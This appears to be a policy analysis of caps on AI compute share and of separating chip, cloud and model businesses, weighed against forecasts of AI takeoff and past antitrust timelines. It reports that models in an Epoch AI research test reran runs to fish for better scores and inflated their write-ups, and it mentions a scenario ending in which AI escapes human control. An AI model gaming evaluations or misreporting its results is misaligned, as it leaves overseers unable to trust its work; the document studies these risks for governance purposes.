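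BIS finally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Many American-owned buyers are exempt.

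The new rule also covers rented compute, which matters for anyone designing a cap. In 2009 BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. BIS (2026) now wants to treat remote access more like a physical shipment. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million points of processing performance, about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between buildings.

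BIS has also limited China's share of some chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. China could therefore receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. Exporters also had to show that Chinese orders would not take factory capacity away from American ones.

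In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, proposed much tighter limits in a draft treaty. The treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. These limits are absolute, so they wouldn't loosen as the world's stock of chips grew. Their purpose is to stop everybody from building superintelligence, a far more ambitious aim than stopping one company from getting too far ahead.

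### The limit on a bank's deposits

Since 1994, American law has capped the share of deposits a company can reach through interstate bank mergers. Under the U.S. Code, regulators may not approve a merger between banks from different states if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10 per cent of all deposits at the country's insured banks and savings institutions. A second limit, of 30 per cent, applies to deposits within a single state, though states can change it. Regulators may waive the national limit if one of the banks is failing, and it doesn't apply to mergers between banks that already belong to the same group.

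The limit left Bank of America little room for another large purchase after it bought FleetBoston in 2004, which raised its share to just under 10 per cent. But the limit applies only to mergers, so a bank can pass 10 per cent by attracting customers. JPMorgan held 11.2 per cent of deposits in early 2023, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits* (2023), an analysis by Risk Quantum. It then bought First Republic, which the limit allowed because First Republic had failed. JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Annual Report* puts its share of retail deposits, a narrower measure, at 11.1 per cent, up two percentage points from 2019.

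The limit has probably kept the biggest banks smaller than they would otherwise be, though it's hard to say by how much. The same limit would do very little in AI, where the leading companies mostly rent or build their compute instead of acquiring it through mergers. A useful cap would also have to cover growth, which is much harsher, because a company that reached the limit would have to give up chips or turn customers away. Copying the exception for failing banks would also be dangerous, because if a large developer collapsed, its strongest competitor could take over its compute, and there would be one fewer rival to watch that competitor.

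### A 10 per cent cap on compute

If Congress had applied the banks' 10 per cent threshold to ownership of AI chips at the end of 2025, no company could have owned more than 2 million of the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold. Google owned about 5 million, so it would have had to give up about 3 million, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic used between them. Meta, with 2.3 million, would also have been over the limit. The five largest owners held 71 per cent of the total and could have kept at most 50 per cent, so at least 4.2 million H100e would have needed new owners.

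A limit on chip ownership would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, because they own few chips. Google could sell its chips above the limit to an investment fund and rent them back the next day.

A cap on use would affect different companies. With 16 million H100e in operation, a 10 per cent limit would be 1.6 million. OpenAI used 1.74 million, or 10.9 per cent, so it would have to give up about 140,000. A ban on owning several layers would let OpenAI keep all of its compute.

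Whether anyone exceeded such a cap would depend on how long new chips take to install and on what counts as a developer's compute. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Including those chips might add roughly 25 per cent to each developer's figure.

| What counts | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
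| Chips in operation, if installation takes three months (16 million) | 10.9% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| Chips in operation, if it takes six months (12 million) | 14.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| All chips sold (20 million) | 8.7% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| 16 million, including models served by other clouds | 13.6% | 9.9% | 9.3% |

A 10 per cent cap would guarantee that at least ten parties had compute, but not that there were ten frontier developers. Much of the world's compute is used for purposes other than developing frontier models, such as running the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. If OpenAI gave up 140,000 H100e and an advertising company rented them, OpenAI would have no new rival.

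### What to count, and whose

The Diffusion Rule's percentages covered chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so they would have counted few of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use. Use matters more than ownership for political power, because a developer can run a secret project just as well on rented chips. But ownership matters too, since an owner can take chips back from its customers when their contracts end. A cap on use would have to count the chips a company could quickly reclaim, or Google could keep millions of chips in reserve.

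Legislators might want to exempt compute that serves customers, since rationing it would raise prices or force people onto worse models. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, so a cap that counted only that half would have put OpenAI's share at roughly 5 per cent. But chips that serve customers can run research agents an hour later, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two uses apart. If the cap counted all compute, a developer at the limit might drop its free users to make room for internal research, and would then be using more of its compute where outsiders can't see it.

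There is also no single right way to compare chips. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing performance, but its memory is roughly a fifth faster, which matters a lot for running trained models. Under a quota based on processing performance, six H20s would count for less than one H100, so a company that wanted to run many AI agents could fill its quota with chips like these. Regulators would need a measure that included memory and networking, and would have to revise it as chip designers adapted.

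A fast-growing total is also awkward to measure. Under the Diffusion Rule, trusted companies were to report the number of their chips at each site every six months. If the world's compute triples in a year, it grows by 73 per cent in six months. A regulator that relied on a six-month-old total would hold companies to less than 6 per cent of the current total. If it relied on a forecast instead, a company could break the law because other companies' data centres opened late.

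The cap would rise with the total. If compute tripled in 2026, the limit would go from 1.6 million H100e to 4.8 million, so a developer could triple its compute every year without breaking the law. But the cap would be much tighter than it looks from the 2025 figures. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute again, it would want almost 7 million H100e at the end of 2026 and would have to do without nearly a third of them.

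Both the bank limit and the Diffusion Rule count affiliates, so a company can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. Neither would stop partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI from pooling two allowances, because they are separate companies. When the Diffusion Rule counted Chinese shareholdings in trusted companies, it added together the stakes of investors with "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert". A cap could likewise add together the chips of developers with such arrangements, though regulators would have to find the arrangements first.

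A cap is harder to enforce on foreign companies. The United States can restrict their purchases of Nvidia chips, but it has little control over a Chinese developer that uses Huawei's. This gap in coverage was small at the end of 2025 because Chinese companies owned little compute, but a strict American cap would make it easier for foreign competitors to catch up. A cap on companies also would not limit how much compute a government could control through several of them. A president who controlled five developers, each with 10 per cent of the world's compute, would control half of it.

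### A lead that comes from better algorithms

A cap limits chips, but a developer can also get ahead by doing more with each chip. Suppose that a company uses exactly 10 per cent of the world's compute and its algorithms are *k* times as efficient as everyone else's. Its share of effective compute is

0.1*k* / (0.1*k* + 0.9)

If *k* is 3, the share is 25 per cent. If *k* is 9, the company can do as much as the rest of the world combined. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a ninefold advantage would take a lead of about 25 months, far longer than any leading developer has had recently. If automated research made algorithms improve five times as fast, a five-month lead would be enough.

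The cap would slow this down somewhat, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. But a company that couldn't buy more chips would also have a stronger reason to look for better algorithms and keep them secret. Inspectors couldn't detect its lead by counting its chips, so somebody would have to test its best internal model.

### Caps and separation together

The table compares separation with a cap on compute used. It adapts the first condition, which becomes whether the route to power depends on what the rule restricts.

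| Condition | Separating the layers | Capping compute used |
|---|---|---|
| The rule restricts the route to power | Mainly at integrated companies such as Google | At any developer whose plan needs more than its share of compute |
| Somebody can see the danger and refuse | A cloud company can refuse but rarely knows when it should | A regulator can see the size of a developer but not its intentions |
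| The developer has no substitute | Often fails, because another cloud may accept the customer | Holds for extra compute, because the limit covers all suppliers; the developer keeps its allowance |
| The rule takes effect in time | Dividing large companies is slow | Can apply before a developer reaches the limit, if Congress acts early |

A cap on shares of compute works better overall than separating layers, mainly because it covers developers that rent their compute. Neither rule would stop a project as small as the attack on HAWK.

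A cap and separation would work better together than either would alone. With a cap, a cloud company could refuse a developer simply because the developer had reached its limit. The cloud company wouldn't need to understand what the developer was doing, and the developer couldn't go to a competitor, as long as all cloud companies reported to a shared register. Separation would help to enforce the cap at companies like Google. If DeepMind's leaders wanted another 2 million H100e, a separate cloud company could check the register and refuse that day, whereas without separation, a regulator waiting for Google's next half-yearly report might not find out until months later. A cap would also stop the leading developers from renting all the compute that Google's former cloud business offered.

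A cap on ownership would work much less well with separation, because it would require at least ten owners of compute. That would be good for prices but would give a developer more suppliers to try. If ten cloud companies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing a developer, the chance that all ten refused would be about 1 in 170,000.

The combination's effect would still depend on who could grant exemptions. A president who could waive the cap on national security grounds could let one loyal developer grow while holding its rivals at 10 per cent, which would be worse than having no cap. Congress could keep the power to grant exemptions and make them expire after a few months. The Diffusion Rule was only a regulation, and a new administration stopped enforcing it by issuing a press release, so Congress would also have to put the cap in a statute.

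## The AI 2027 forecasts: whether separation could take effect in time

Even a well-drafted statute has to take effect before somebody gains decisive capability, and forecasters disagree by years about how long that leaves.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the shortest timetables. In its scenario, the AI of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, learns to do all of the company's programming in early 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its research goes only about four times as fast, partly because experiments still take time on scarce chips. The AI then learns to choose and interpret the experiments too. It builds a better AI researcher, which builds an even better one, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Its rivals start only months behind, but their AI researchers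 are slightly worse, so they improve more slowly and the gap grows.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI escapes human control. In the other, a very small group of people keeps control. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20 per cent to 50. Separate ownership would do little against such an order. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors expects power to end up by default with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

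*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for these events, but put even odds on somewhat later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had at first run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to 75 per cent.

### The November 2026 update

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario had reached five months later. Three months earlier, even their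 most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at less than 4 per cent.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

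- February 2027, from their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate
- July or September 2027, from extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement
- late 2027, from extending Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI leads
- mid-2028, from extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up

The forecasts depend heavily on one company's data. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models.

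Doubling the pace of AI progress also requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour, which Cotra (2026) roughly estimates at tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so if compute grows as before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's estimate.

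Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts those polls. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI's researchers, when the company asked them, typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. By his calculation, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The full benefit of AI must be larger, though, because the comparison was with an older model rather than with no AI.

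He also points out that Google's newest models have caught up in public tests. Six months earlier, many people, including him, had thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead by using better models internally. Google's catching up is some of the best evidence against the claim that a small lead must grow, although Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

Other forecasters expect slower progress too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli adds that an AI could be excellent at AI research and still lack the data to master other fields. An AI that could only design better models would not be enough for someone plotting to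 seize power.

### Whether software can keep speeding itself up

In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI. The fastest version would need no additional chips, because better software would let the same chips do more research. The obstacle is diminishing returns, since each improvement tends to take more work than the last.

Davidson reduces the dispute to one question: when the total research done so far doubles, how many times does software double? Call the answer *r*. If *I* is the total research to date and *S* is how much research each chip can do, then in suitable units

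*S* = *I*^*r*

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research accumulates at a speed proportional to *S*. Its growth rate is therefore proportional to

*S* / *I* = *I*^(*r* − 1)

The pace of progress rises over time only if *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling of total research takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer, so progress slows.

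In practice AI takes over research gradually. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this and finds that an explosion needs both of the following:

λη > β  and  λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. Improvements in AI raise the research done per chip at a rate η and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do at a rate μ. The parameter σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. In words, research per chip has to rise fast enough, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both are needed because more research per chip can't make up for tasks AI is unable to do, and an AI that could do every task would still be short of chips to do them on.

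In each condition, dividing the left side by the right gives a return that has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, where the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. The explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of research would eventually take only about 5 per cent less time than the one before, so even if an explosion occurred, it could start slowly.

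#### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips used to test their ideas. According to Denain and Wu, the work before a final training run includes trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that companies never release. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats a shortage of compute for experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

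*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to historical data and gets opposite answers. In the first, researchers can largely replace compute, so adding many more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and finds that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Which result is right depends mainly on whether small experiments can reliably predict what will work in very large AI models.

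A third possibility lies between these. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company would naturally give more chips to researchers who had become more productive, and that this brings AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up below half. He concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

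#### A test of whether AI can invent a method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a whole research project by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each had to invent a way of improving an already trained model that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique.

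Sol at first seemed to achieve 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15 per cent for equal training time. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable's technique didn't work. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so people had to check everything.

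The training data of two newer models probably included the human technique, but neither model could fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reconstructing the technique from its training, while Fable 5.1 tried the technique but abandoned it. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

This result is hard to reconcile with a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. It is easier to reconcile with METR's findings, because a model can save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments and still be poor at running a project alone. The test also covered only one technique, and Epoch says recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

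### A three-month lead at ten times the pace

If AI multiplied the pace of progress by ten, a developer three months ahead would have a lead of

10 × 3 months = 30 months

measured in progress at the old pace. The calculation assumes that the follower speeds up just as much, three months later. If only the leader sped up, it would make ten months' progress every month while the follower made one, and the gap would widen by nine months' worth each month.

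A tenfold speed-up is an extreme assumption, because by Cotra's rule of squaring it would require human researchers to work at least a hundred times faster. But it isn't absurd once AI can do all the research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate a 60 per cent chance that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten years. At the doubled pace METR found, a three-month lead is worth only six months of progress at the normal pace.

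### How long separation has taken

Past remedies, whether lawsuits or statutes, have taken far longer than three months.

| Remedy | Started | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T lawsuit | Filed November 1974 | Local phone companies became independent in January 1984 | 9 years 1 month |
| Google search lawsuit | Filed October 2020 | Judge ordered remedies in September 2025; they took effect in February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
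| Microsoft lawsuit | Filed May 1998 | Judge ordered a break-up in June 2000; an appeals court overturned it a year later | Never |
| Hepburn Act | Signed June 1906 | Railways' ban on carrying their own goods began in May 1908 | 1 year 10 months |
| Glass-Steagall Act | Signed June 1933 | Deadline for banks to separate, June 1934 | 1 year |

The Google remedies didn't include a break-up. Statutes worked faster because Congress could set a date without first proving that each company had broken the law, but the table leaves out the years it can take to pass a statute. Companies can also fight a statute in court. Congress ordered the break-up of sprawling electricity holding companies in 1935, and the Supreme Court didn't uphold the main provisions until 1946.

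The Sanders bill's 90-day deadline is the shortest proposed, but if AI progress were ten times as fast as before, even 90 days would allow thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. Jayapal's framework isn't yet a bill, so it has no legal deadline. If Congress passed a version of it in July 2027 and gave companies a year, as it gave the banks, they would finish in July 2028. That would be after most of the AI Futures Project's dates but before Patel's.

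### Three kinds of takeoff

What separation could achieve depends on takeoff speed and on what limits it.

In a slow takeoff, progress never accelerates much and superintelligence is still more than ten years away. Congress would have time to pass a separation law, the courts to review it, and companies to split up carefully. But companies would also have time to find ways around the law. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' affiliates earn up to 5 per cent of their revenue from kinds of securities business that Glass-Steagall had restricted. By 1996 it had raised the limit to 25 per cent, three years before Congress repealed the barriers. AI companies would look for similar gaps in licences and long-term contracts, so regulators would have to keep updating the rule. Rivals would also have time to catch up even without separation.

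**A fast takeoff limited by compute.** In this scenario, AI researchers produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them, so their developer needs more chips. A request for a million more is hard to hide, and a separate supplier could refuse it. How much this would slow the developer depends on how much progress relies on compute for experiments, which is disputed. If a cloud company withdrew half of the developer's research compute, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would slow by only 27 per cent, but it would slow by half if extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

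A separation rule would have to be in force already, because Google's leaders could move chips from customers to Gemini in days, long before a court could make them sell the cloud business. As OpenAI and Anthropic come to own more hardware, a supplier's refusal will probably hurt them less each year. The case for separation is strongest if all the other clouds are full, because a developer refused by one supplier would then struggle to find another.

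Separate ownership of chips, clouds and models would matter least in a fast takeoff driven by software. The developer could accelerate on the chips it already has, without making a suspicious request for more, and a refusal by Nvidia or TSMC to sell it more would come too late. A cloud company could still switch off the chips the developer rents if it learned of the danger within weeks. But if the software had become ten times as efficient, the developer could lose 90 per cent of its chips and still do as much research as it had before the improvement. Inspectors who could test the best internal model would be far more useful than separate ownership, provided they were already inside the company.

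Nobody knows which of these will happen. Tadepalli's 49 per cent is a rough estimate for the software-driven kind, and the need for experiments would lower it. Legislators can't wait for forecasters to agree. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

### Starting early and stopping halfway

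Supporters of separation can reply that a rule adopted now would affect what each company owns when a takeoff begins, even if companies hadn't finished complying. A ban on new combinations could take effect the day the president signed it, since no company would have to sell anything. It would keep OpenAI and Anthropic dependent on outside suppliers and stop Nvidia from buying a frontier developer.

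The reply partly holds even for a software-driven takeoff. If developers can't add many chips during the critical months, the number each starts with determines how many AI researchers it can run. But this supports a horizontal cap more than separation, because a cap would also cover developers that rent their chips.

A forced break-up, unlike a ban on new combinations, carries the danger of being unfinished when takeoff begins. AT&T needed two years to divide itself after agreeing to do so. If Google were halfway through a similar process when takeoff began, it would be copying data, moving staff and changing who had access to which systems, which would give thieves and disloyal insiders more chances to steal a model. The new cloud company might still depend on Google's engineers to run its data centres, and so be unable to refuse Google anything. Google would also be distracted just as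 it had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of them could pull ahead.

An unfinished break-up would also give a president new leverage. Google would need officials to approve buyers for its businesses and perhaps to extend its deadline. A president could trade those approvals for influence over Gemini, as he could with charter renewals. Congress could reduce that risk by banning new combinations immediately and leaving existing companies whole until a later, fixed date that only another statute could change. But under that plan, Google would still own its chips, cloud and Gemini during the critical months of a fast takeoff.
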